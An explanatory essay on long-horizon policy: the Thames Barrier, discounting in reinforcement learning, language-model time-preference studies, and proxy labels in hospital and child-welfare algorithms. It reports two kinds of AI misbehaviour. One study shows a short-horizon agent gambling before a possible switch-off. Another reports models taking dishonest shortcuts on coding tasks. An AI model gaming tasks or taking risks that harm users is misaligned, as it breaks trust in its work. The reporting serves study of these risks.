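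Even a simple indicator, such as how often the Thames Barrier closes, can mislead. Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* (2014) counts four closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and more than 100 from 2000 until the winter of 2013–14. That winter, staff closed the gates 43 times by mid-February, but 38 of those closures were to control river flooding after heavy rain. The total for the year reached 50. A plan that changed course after 50 closures in any one year would have responded to a wet winter as if the sea had risen, so it makes sense to use an average over several years.

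### When the warning comes late

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers that London may need to replace the Barrier between 2050 and 2060, because staff are using the gates more often than expected. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site that covered the report. Earlier public estimates were between £6 billion and £9 billion (Rosanes, *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*).

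If construction takes 30 years, as officials estimate, and London needs the new barrier by 2060, work has to start by 2030, ten years before the deadline for choosing an option. For the barrier to be ready by 2050, work should have started in 2020. Thirty years may be pessimistic, but the present Barrier opened in 1984, 31 years after the flood that prompted it.

The Financial Times also reported that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. Some officials doubt that this work is feasible because so many landowners would have to take part. The Environment Agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, so it can't simply order the work.

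The official deadline for the new or upgraded barrier is still 2070, and the officials may be wrong. But their warning shows that an adaptive plan can fail even when the monitoring works, if the trigger comes too late to choose, finance and build the response. Putting off the spending is also very tempting, because at a 3% discount rate, delaying £20 billion by ten years cuts its present value by about a quarter, even if nobody learns anything in the meantime.

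### What a council needs in order to revise

The council needs only a tide gauge to see whether the sea has risen, and the gauge will measure the same thing in 2040 as it does today. To find out whether extra teaching has worked, however, the council needs a comparison group that it can follow for decades.

The council could get such a group by introducing the programme in stages. Suppose it draws lots to decide which half of its districts start in 2027 and which half start in 2030. Children in the later districts who turn five between 2027 and 2029 never get the teaching at that age. Researchers can compare them with children in the earlier districts for the rest of their lives, even though every later class gets the programme. This works because the teaching has to happen at a particular age. It would work less well for projects like the latrines in Zimbabwe, which are useful at any age.

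Following everyone by survey is expensive, so the council would also need linked health, school and tax records. New Zealand's national statistics office, Stats NZ, runs a system of this kind, the Integrated Data Infrastructure, which links records of schooling, hospital care, income, benefits and contact with the courts. A researcher could use it to see whether people who went to certain schools later earned more or spent less time in hospital.

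Stats NZ removes names and encrypts identifying numbers before researchers see the data. Researchers need approval for each project and must work in a secure environment, and staff check their results before release. Nobody may use the system to make a decision about an individual, so a school couldn't look up a particular pupil's family.

These rules reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it. Someone who knows a person's birth month, school and last three jobs might recognise a record with no name on it. New Zealanders also can't opt out, and some Māori researchers argue that Māori should govern data about their own people. The linked wage data begin only in 1999 and largely omit people after they emigrate, so if the teaching helped some pupils get good jobs in Australia, the results would understate its effect.

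Someone with the power to act on the evidence also has to review it by a set date. Scotland's 2012 law on minimum alcohol pricing, for example, provided for the policy to end after six years in force unless the Scottish Parliament voted to keep it, and required ministers to report on its effects after five. In 2023 Public Health Scotland estimated that the policy had reduced deaths caused entirely by alcohol by 13.4%, using England as the comparison. The next year Parliament voted to keep the minimum price and raise it from 50p to 65p a unit.

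Parliament had to decide because doing nothing would have ended the policy. A review that only makes recommendations is easier to ignore, especially once a programme has staff and parents who depend on it. But six years was too short to measure the policy's full effect on diseases that develop slowly, such as cancer, so a renewal vote shouldn't be the last review.

Reviewers should also agree beforehand what result would lead them to stop or expand a programme. If a programme has no effect and they test the accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is about a 19% chance that at least one test will seem to show an effect. Officials who can choose which of the ten results to act on can justify a wide range of decisions. Where software makes the decisions, the ability to stop a programme also depends on whether the system lets people correct it.

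### Commitment and revision

Making policies easy to stop also makes it easy for a later government to stop good ones. Suppose a project costs 10 a year for ten years and returns 180 only if it is finished. If completion is certain, the project is worth 80 after costs. If there is a 10% chance of cancellation at the start of each year after the first, the chance of completion is 39%. The expected return falls to about 70 and the expected cost to about 65, so the project is worth about 5. A government that expects this much risk of cancellation may reasonably decide not to start.

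But making a policy hard to change also makes mistakes harder to correct. How hard it should be to change depends on how uncertain its effects are and how much of its benefit depends on completing it. A half-built barrier protects nobody, so a government should question the plan before construction starts and then make cancellation difficult.

Canada's pension scheme combines its provincial consent rule with a review by federal and provincial finance ministers every three years. If contributions are too low and the ministers can't agree on what to do, contributions rise automatically and pensions stop keeping pace with inflation. This makes it harder for ministers to ignore a bad forecast.

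The extra teaching needs less protection than a pension or a barrier because each class finishes within a year, and a later council that cancels the programme can't take away what earlier pupils have gained. A greater danger is that the council will cancel it too soon because of disappointing early results, as a city that judged Boston's preschools only by test scores might have done.

The follow-up may therefore need more protection than the teaching. A later council can restart the lessons with a new class. But if it loses the record of which districts started first, or refuses access to the linked data, researchers may never find out what the first classes gained.

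## How far ahead AI systems look

A council can decide how many years of consequences to count. If it hands day-to-day teaching decisions to a system that learns from rewards, the system's designers make part of that choice when they set a number called the discount factor. Nobody chooses how far into the future a language model's advice extends, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers.

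### The discount factor

In reinforcement learning, designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), once for each step of delay. The system then learns to increase the expected value of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps counts as 8.1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if γ is 1, delay makes no difference.

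This looks like the formula for present value, but designers often choose γ for different reasons. When a task has no end, the undiscounted sum can be infinite for both good and bad policies, and a γ below 1 keeps it finite. A lower γ also tends to make training faster and more stable. Designers may pick 0.99 because it works well, without considering how much a benefit in thirty years should count.

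If a system earns a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). AI researchers call this total the effective horizon, a measure of how far ahead the system looks. When γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. The first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and later steps carry the rest.

With one step a day, 100 steps is a little over three months. A reward one year away keeps only 2.6% of its weight, equivalent to a discount rate of about 3,800% a year. A reward thirty years away is weighted by 0.99^10,950, or about 10⁻⁴⁸, so the council's £3,000 benefit counts for practically nothing in the system's decisions. To match the Treasury's 3% a year, the designers would need γ^365 = 1/1.03, which gives a γ of about 0.99992 and an effective horizon of about 34 years.

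The length of a step matters as much as γ does. The following table keeps γ at 0.99.

| Length of one step | Effective horizon | Value of £3,000 in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 100 days | Less than a penny |
| Week | 1.9 years | Less than a penny |
| School term (three a year) | 33 years | £1,214 |
| Year | 100 years | £2,219 |

By coincidence, a system that makes one decision per term with a γ of 0.99 gives the benefit almost the same value as the Treasury would (£1,236). An official who knows only that γ is 0.99 can't tell whether the system looks three months ahead or a century.

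### Why a larger γ isn't enough

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99992 doesn't help a system account for outcomes that never appear in its training. A system learns from episodes, which are series of steps with a beginning and an end. If every episode covers one school year, the system never receives a reward for anything that happens when a student is 35, even with a γ of 1. The designers could build a simulation that runs for thirty years, but they would have to program in the long-run effects of teaching, which nobody knows well.

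Even if the designers have records of pay at 35, the system must still work out which earlier actions produced that reward, a problem called credit assignment. One decision a day for thirty years adds up to 10,950 actions, and a single pay figure has to serve as feedback on all of them. In the simplest methods, each update passes information about a reward back by only one step, so information about pay at 35 takes many updates to reach the decisions made at age five.

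The feedback is also very noisy. Suppose that a year of extra teaching raises adult pay by 0.04 SD, the average adult effect in the childhood trials, and that good choices in 190 daily lessons contribute equally. One good choice then adds about 0.0002 SD. A trial would need about 350 million children in each group to detect that effect, using the earlier sample-size conventions. A learning system can do better by treating similar lessons alike, but a child's adult pay will still depend mostly on things unrelated to any one lesson.

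An AI system can neglect late consequences because it has a low discount factor or because it doesn't look far enough ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses two numbers to describe how language models play games: the discount factor, which is the weight a player gives to later outcomes, and the chance that the player looks only one step ahead. Either cause can look like impatience to an observer, but a larger discount factor won't make a player that looks only one step ahead consider later outcomes.

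### Short horizons and gambling

A horizon that is too short can make a system take risks as well as neglect late benefits. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that acts for someone else (the principal). The agent has a limited resource, such as money or a user's patience, and has to stop when it runs out.

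In one example, an AI assistant earns 10 points when the user is satisfied and 1 point when the user is neutral. It loses 20 points when the user is dissatisfied and 100 when very dissatisfied. If the running total falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

| Action | Possible reactions | Average points | Average with 10 points and one round left |
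|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is the best on average. But an assistant with 10 points can't lose more than 10, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. In the last round it therefore chooses the very detailed answer, although the user suffers the full harm if that answer goes wrong.

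When many rounds remain, an early end would deprive the assistant of all its later rewards. So if it has few points, its best plan is to take the safe action, asking for more detail, until it has enough points to continue after a mistake. If it has plenty, it chooses the action with the highest average reward. In one of their numerical comparisons, Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the agent stopped choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

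A principal who cares about the long run can therefore end up with an agent that gambles, just because the agent's horizon is shorter. Suppose the council will switch off its teaching system if reading scores fall below a limit, and scores are close to that limit in the system's final term. The system's best choice could then be an untested method that might raise scores sharply or set the class back by a year. The system earns no further reward after the switch-off, so any harm to the children after that point would not reduce its reward.

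A bigger penalty wouldn't necessarily help. In the example, raising the worst loss from 100 points to 1,000 makes no difference to an assistant that has only 10 to lose. Lengthening the agent's horizon can help, but it has to be extended further when the safe action is only slightly safer than the risky one. These results come from proofs and simulations with a perfectly rational agent, a single resource and known odds. They show how a short horizon can affect incentives, but not how often real systems behave this way.

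### A medical case

Researchers have tried for years to train systems that recommend treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and have to keep adjusting both.

Much of this research follows a system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The records run from 24 hours before sepsis began to 48 hours after, in four-hour steps, so an episode has at most 18 steps. At each step the system chooses one of 25 dose combinations, with five levels for each of the two treatments. The outcome is whether the patient dies within 90 days.

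This set-up avoids much of the discounting problem. The reward for survival comes at the end of the recorded treatment, so the 90-day outcome is never more than 18 steps away. With a γ of 0.99, it keeps 84% of its weight even at the first step. Designers could do the same for schooling by ending a one-year episode with a reward based on pay at 35. But the records would have to come from children taught thirty years ago, and the system would still have to divide credit among the lessons.

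Other sepsis systems have a much shorter horizon. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses records of 19,418 patients and counts only deaths within 48 hours of a patient's last observation, which occurred in 9.2% of cases. A patient who died three days after that observation would count as a treatment success by this measure but a failure by the 90-day one.

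Some designers add rewards that arrive within hours. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares several common reward designs. One rewards only survival at the end. Another combines an organ failure score with lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. A third uses NEWS2, an early-warning score that British hospitals calculate from pulse, breathing and other routine signs.

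The argument for these nearer rewards is that survival in intensive care is a poor guide to the quality of treatment. A strong patient may survive bad treatment, and a very ill one may die despite the best treatment. *medR* (2026) warns that a system rewarded only for survival can learn from such accidents, which it calls "superstitious learning". In its tests on sepsis and mechanical ventilation, the survival-only reward produced the lowest return of the rewards compared. *medR* instead rewards improvements in the patient's immediate condition, then uses survival to check whether that reward leads to good treatment. This check is important because a treatment can improve an early measure while raising the death rate, as the heart drugs in the CAST trial did.

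These evaluations rely on old records of patients treated by doctors, not by the systems. A standard method estimates how a new policy would have performed by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. If doctor and system agree 80% of the time, independently at each step, they agree at all 18 steps for only about 350 of the 19,418 patients. Full matches become much rarer over longer horizons. Over thirty years of daily decisions, even 99.9% agreement on each decision would leave about one matching person in 57,000.

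The evidence from sepsis so far covers 90 days at most. A survival reward counts a patient who is alive on day 90 but can never work again as a full success, and weighing that outcome properly would require a ten-year horizon.

### Asking language models to wait

Language models also learn partly from rewards, but these usually depend on how people or software rate an answer, not on what happens years after someone follows it. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the models' time preferences by offering them choices between money now and more money later.

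A common test is the Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists designed for people. It has 27 such choices, and a score called k summarises the answers:

value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × days of delay).

A higher k means less patience. Someone who finds $54 today and $55 in 117 days equally attractive has a k of about 0.00016. Someone who finds $11 today as good as $30 in a week has a k of about 0.25.

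Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave the questionnaire to two small models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to a Gemini and a Claude model. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 and the other three had 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for the human comparison group in the original research. The models therefore discounted about 5 to 8 times less steeply than that group. The paper gives the range as 3 to 8 times, but the 3 comes from asking Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user.

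Human patience is a low standard for AI systems, though. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares research on waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, notes that the discount rates observed in humans and animals are 10 to 100 times as high as the risk of dying before a reward arrives would justify.

The models also look much less patient over decades. The questionnaire covers delays of up to about six months, so it is weak evidence about choices over thirty years. But if the same formula held for that long, a k of 0.0016 would make the council's £3,000 worth £162 today, compared with £21 at the human score and £1,236 at the Treasury's rate. An adviser that seems patient about next month's money could therefore still reject the extra teaching.

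Even over short delays, how patient a model appears depends on the method. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also kept raising the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find when a model would switch to waiting. By this method Qwen3-4B had a median k of 0.018, which made it slightly less patient than the human group. When they asked it to reason before answering, it switched to waiting on only 10 of the 27 questions. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, reasoning that it could use the money for immediate needs. Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake when answering as a heroin user, and chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. Neither model seems to have a stable discount rate that the questionnaire could measure.

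### An investment with a deadline

A second experiment in the same June 2026 study tested whether models could keep track of a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 prompts each. Every prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most also set a deadline for the result to count, from one month to fifty years away.

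When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so the right answer didn't depend on patience. The study's main model, a small one called Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, still chose the ten-year option 47 to 53% of the time. It almost always picked whichever option was listed first, and when the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same option in no more than 6% of cases.

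The választások of an older version, Qwen3-4B, changed more gradually with the deadline but were wrong more often. It chose the ten-year option in 55% of cases when the deadline was one year away, 82% at two years and 92% at five. It seems to have treated a longer deadline as a general cue to prefer later payments, without checking whether the payment would arrive.

Several of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models reasoned about the deadline. These models almost never chose the larger sum when the deadline was under ten years and almost always chose it at ten, which suggests a simple cut-off rule. But the larger sum always arrived at ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same pattern. Moving the payment to year seven or year twelve would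 show whether the models were reasoning about the deadline or applying a fixed cut-off.

With no deadline, the answers come closer to measuring patience. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the larger sum in 94% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 55%, but that average means very little, because it chose the larger sum 94% of the time when that option was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. Anyone who asks a model to compare an early benefit with a late one should at least ask in both orders.

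GPT-5.4 also chose the later reward more often when it was larger, taking $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and $300,000 in all of them. Giving up $20,000 in six months for $100,000 in ten years is equivalent to earning about 18.5% a year. When the model turned that down, it was applying a far higher discount rate than any government uses for public projects, or perhaps allowing for the risk of never receiving the money.

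### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to make the small model more patient by changing its internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers that distinguished short-term from long-term answers, and added or subtracted it as the model produced text, a technique called steering.

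At the most effective setting, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%. Stronger steering made the model's text incoherent. Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22. It had little effect in layer 26, where the researchers could detect the pattern most accurately (99.2% of the time).

The researchers also asked the model 13 open questions, such as what a team should focus on in a major organisational challenge. The model wrote more about resilience and strategy when steered towards the long term, and more about urgent steps when steered towards the short term. Another language model scored these answers, and the researchers didn't check its scores against human ratings.

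The experiment is suggestive evidence that developers could one day adjust a model's time preference directly. But it involved one small model, and pushing a model towards later options in general wouldn't necessarily improve its judgement about them. It could make the deadline problem worse by leading the model to choose the ten-year payment even more often when the money would arrive too late. For an official who wants a model to use a 3% rate over sixty years, saying so in the question is a more obvious first step than steering.

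### Earlier and later tests

However, models don't always respond to written instructions about time. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then offered them choices involving small sums of money over several weeks. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, changed their choices by nearly the largest amount the test could measure. GPT-4o sometimes made less patient choices when told to think of the future.

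The same two models became more patient when told to answer as a finance minister, and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Other models either gave identical answers whatever the instructions, or gave answers that varied so widely that Mazyaki and colleagues compare these models to random number generators.

The 12 models are now old, and the stakes in the test were tiny. A typical choice was between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. Choosing to wait implies a discount factor of at least 0.95 over four weeks, which allows an annual discount rate as high as 95%. The test can't distinguish someone with that rate from someone who discounts at 3% a year, so it gives almost no information about decisions that span decades.

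The June 2026 results look better for the newest models, but the two studies tested different abilities. A model can work out that a payment in year ten misses a deadline in year two and still be inconsistent about how much a delay should matter. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models sums of up to about $85 over various delays. Standard discounting predicts an orderly increase in willingness to wait as the reward for waiting grows or the delay shrinks. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

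For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (September 2026), Ozer and Nti gave the Kirby questionnaire to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model answered it 30 times under each of five conditions. With no special instructions, each model had a median discount rate (k) between 0.0003 and 0.006, so all seven looked more patient than the human comparison group.

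A single sentence could make the models less patient. Ozer and Nti told the models that they were under pressure. At the start of a new conversation, this raised k to 2.8 times its normal level on average, though three of the seven models barely changed. When the same sentence came after a model had already answered the questions once, k rose 12.6-fold. The most likely explanation is that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. An official who asks "are you sure?" about a thirty-year appraisal could get a different discount rate without noticing.

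### What stated choices show about action

A language model that answers these questionnaires doesn't receive the money or wait for it, so its answers may reflect how people write about patience more than how the model would act with a real budget. The questionnaires also ask about the chooser's own reward, whereas a council needs advice about benefits to other people. A model could choose to wait for a hypothetical $55 and still leave a child's health in adulthood out of an appraisal.

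Researchers have found gaps between models' stated and actual choices in other areas. Abels and colleagues first used standard questionnaires to measure how much models seemed to care about their own payoff, other players, inequality and the environment. The results did not consistently predict how the models behaved in three games about shared resources and collective risks. A model's behavior in one game partly predicted its behavior in another, which suggests that the models had real tendencies that the questionnaires did not capture.

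Ozer and Nti saw a similar gap with shortcuts. Some models that almost never endorsed a shortcut in a hypothetical dilemma often took one when working on a coding task they couldn't complete honestly. Neither study tested time preferences in action, so these may carry over better than social preferences or attitudes to shortcuts. Testing this would require watching a model spend a budget over many simulated years, with some benefits arriving late.

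### Long tasks and distant consequences

AI developers often describe their newest systems as having a long "time horizon", meaning that the systems can complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, at 16 hours or more, which means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person at least that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and has described a later result, for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, as not robust.

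How long a system runs does not determine how far ahead it considers consequences. A model can take a few seconds to calculate the present value of a sea wall over sixty years. A thermostat can run for twenty years and respond only to the current temperature. A coding agent may work for 16 hours towards a reward that depends only on whether its program passes a set of tests that evening.

A system that can handle longer tasks may well produce a better appraisal, because it can read more studies and check more calculations. But longer tasks also make credit assignment harder, since a single score at the end is the only feedback on a larger number of actions.

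## Choosing the goal and the data for an AI decision system

A council may want its children to do well, but nobody can train a model directly on that goal. A predictive model learns from past cases with recorded outcomes, and the outcome it learns to predict is called its target label. Whoever picks the label decides much of what the system is for, often while trying to solve a practical data problem.

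### From an aim to a label

Suppose the council wants a model to rank five-year-olds for the extra teaching. Its officials agree that doing well means good health, close friendships and decent pay at 35. They can't link those outcomes to early school records, so they decide to use outcomes at 16 instead. School files at that age contain exam results and absences but nothing about friendship and very little about health, so the officials choose exam results. The software supplier then asks for a yes-or-no outcome, and the label becomes "left school without qualifications".

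Each step loses something. Bringing the date forward leaves out everything that happens between 16 and 35. Choosing exams leaves out health and friendship. With a yes-or-no label, a pupil who fails by one mark gets the same label as one who can't read, so teaching that took a child from the bottom of the scale to just below the pass mark wouldn't change the label. Pupils who moved away before 16 have no result, so the model can't be trained on their outcomes. The model may still predict exam failure very accurately, and a supplier could truthfully advertise that accuracy.

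Records also overrepresent problems, because agencies usually open a file when something has gone wrong. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) notes that researchers have consistently criticised child welfare software for predicting maltreatment and overlooking families' strengths. A county database is unlikely to include a grandmother who collects the children from school every day, though she may matter a great deal to them.

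### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a badly chosen label is hospital software that uses future medical costs as a proxy for how ill patients are. American hospitals use it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and easier access to appointments. One widely sold product predicted costs over the next year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the product's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

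The product predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and White patients, so an engineer who checked its predictions only against actual costs would have found nothing wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they found it harder to get care.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. A label based on avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, gave a figure in between. The choice of label, which could easily have passed for a technical detail, nearly doubled Black patients' share of the places.

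The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost. This reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. That result comes from rescoring old records, so it shows who would have been selected but not whether their health would have improved. Counting chronic illnesses is also an imperfect label, because it treats mild and severe cases alike and misses people no doctor has diagnosed.

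News reports identified the product as Optum's Impact Pro, and New York's regulators asked Optum's parent company to either show that the product did not discriminate or stop using it. In a 2021 playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues advised organisations to write down each algorithm's ideal target beside its actual target and check the gap for different groups. A 2024 federal rule required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination by such tools, but it did not specify which label the tools should use.

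### Why Allegheny County predicts removal from home

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, received 15,768 reports about children's safety in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect. For other calls, such as those about truancy or a parent's drug use, county staff called screeners choose whether to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each call a score from 1 to 20. The tool's current label, the outcome it is trained to predict, is whether a judge orders the child's removal from home within two years.

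The developers wanted to know how likely a child was to come to harm if nobody intervened. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) explains that this would require records of children for whom nobody intervened after a call, and such records don't exist. So the developers looked for a proxy. Deaths and near-deaths are objective, but in about five years only 21 children had died or nearly died more than 50 days after an earlier call. The county had no meaningful record of confirmed maltreatment for the less severe calls. The remaining candidates were placement in foster care and another call to the hotline.

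The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicted both another call about a child and the child's removal from home, and showed screeners the higher score. But another call was a poor sign of danger, because parents fighting over custody may report each other repeatedly. Calls also over-represent Black families, and screeners found that many high scores didn't fit their cases. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, therefore kept only the prediction of removal.

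Removal is a decision by the authorities, and it can be a rescue or a mistake. A child whom relatives quietly take in after a beating is labeled as not removed. If a judge removes a child who would have been safe at home, the model's prediction of removal still counts as correct.

The default is to investigate if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home. The default is not to investigate if the score is 12 or less and no child under seven lives there. Supervisors can override either default, and often do. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says investigators never see the score, which should stop it from directly influencing the removals the model is meant to predict.

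### What the evaluations found

The tool changed whom the county investigates. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), a summary of work by two Stanford researchers, the share of discretionary calls that led to an investigation rose by only 2 percentage points, but the county investigated fewer low-scoring calls and considerably more high-scoring ones. Over the next six months, further reports and removals fell.

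The researchers compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from afterwards, a period that included the first year of the pandemic. As a check, they looked at abuse calls, which screeners must pass on whatever the score. Further reports rose for those calls, which is some evidence that the tool helped with other calls. However, the county opened fewer cases after both kinds of call, by 20% and 18%, so other policies probably caused that drop.

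Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as success. The earlier evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody called again within two months. By these measures, a tool can become more accurate by agreeing more closely with the county and its callers. FREOPP, a think tank that favours predictive tools, reports a 23% fall in deaths and near-deaths in Allegheny. That would be much better evidence of safety, but a count as small as the developers' 21 can change by a fifth through chance alone.

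The findings on race look contradictory at first. The county says the tool reduced racial disparities. It cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which, among the highest-risk calls, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates fell from 10.6% to 1.8%. In a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, the overall gap in investigations halved. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that following Allegheny's algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap, which workers reduced to 9% by using their judgement (Pandey and Saxena, 2026, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*).

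Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who didn't, while Cheng and colleagues compared screeners who had the tool with the tool by itself. Together, the studies are evidence for giving screeners a score and against making decisions by the score alone.

Screeners also seem to notice when a score is wrong. A software fault in the first year showed them some incorrect scores, and their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the ones on the screen. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined transcripts of discussions among caseworkers and found that caseworkers ignored middling scores and seldom changed a decision to match the algorithm. This protects families from some errors but also limits how much an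 accurate score can help.

### The criticisms and the county's replies

Critics say that the tool predicts the child welfare system's own behaviour. The county replies that a judge decides on each removal after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is reasonably independent. This is a partial answer, because the judge sees only the families that the county has investigated and taken to court.

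Hospital records are a better test. In the 2019 rebuild, Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk call as after other calls. The score was a weaker guide to injury for Black children, whose ratio was 1.23, than for other children, whose ratio was 1.60. As a control, the developers checked cancer, which a maltreatment score should not predict. The link was weak across all children and could have been due to chance, but among non-Black children the ratio was 1.68, slightly higher than for abusive injury. That estimate is rough because cancer is rare, but it suggests that the score may partly reflect how often a family uses the hospital.

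Other objections concern poverty and disability. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that such tools oversample the poor, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). The data include publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, so parents who pay for a private therapist appear in them less. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, found that using county services for conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder could raise a family's score, an effect the group called "permanent suspicion".

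The county says that scores change as the data change, and that unfounded reports are erased by law after about 16 months. But that rule covers reports of maltreatment, and the 2019 version of the tool also used whether a person had ever received behavioural health services. Erin Dalton, who directs the department, defends the tool by arguing that workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", as she put it in an article republished by NCJA, a criminal justice association. Her argument is reasonable, since before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-scoring calls and dismissed a quarter of the highest-scoring ones. It supports using records in some form, but it doesn't justify using every item in them.

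By January 2023 the US Justice Department was examining whether Allegheny County's child welfare algorithm discriminated against disabled people (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny*, 2023). A lawyer filed or assisted with complaints for three families (ABA Journal, *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*). The inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026, according to *The Number That Knocks*, a campaigning investigation by PMC Intelligence Desk (2026).

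The tool was still in use in October 2026. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, now describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The technical reports describe a model that predicts removals, so the page gives the tool's aim instead of the label the model was trained to predict. In 2024 the county was considering showing screeners several scores, each for a different outcome, which would make this confusion less likely.

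A label closer to what people care about doesn't remove every problem. New York City's tool was trained on cases in which a child came to severe harm. But according to *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, a strongly critical Defector article, it also counts a family's past contact with the agency, even when investigators found no abuse.

The harm from a wrong score also depends on what officials do with it. *AI Mismatches* (2025) describes another Allegheny model, Hello Baby, which the county uses to decide which families with a new baby to offer early support. A mistakenly high score from Hello Baby gets a family an offer it doesn't need, while one from the screening tool gets it investigated.

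### Goodhart's law

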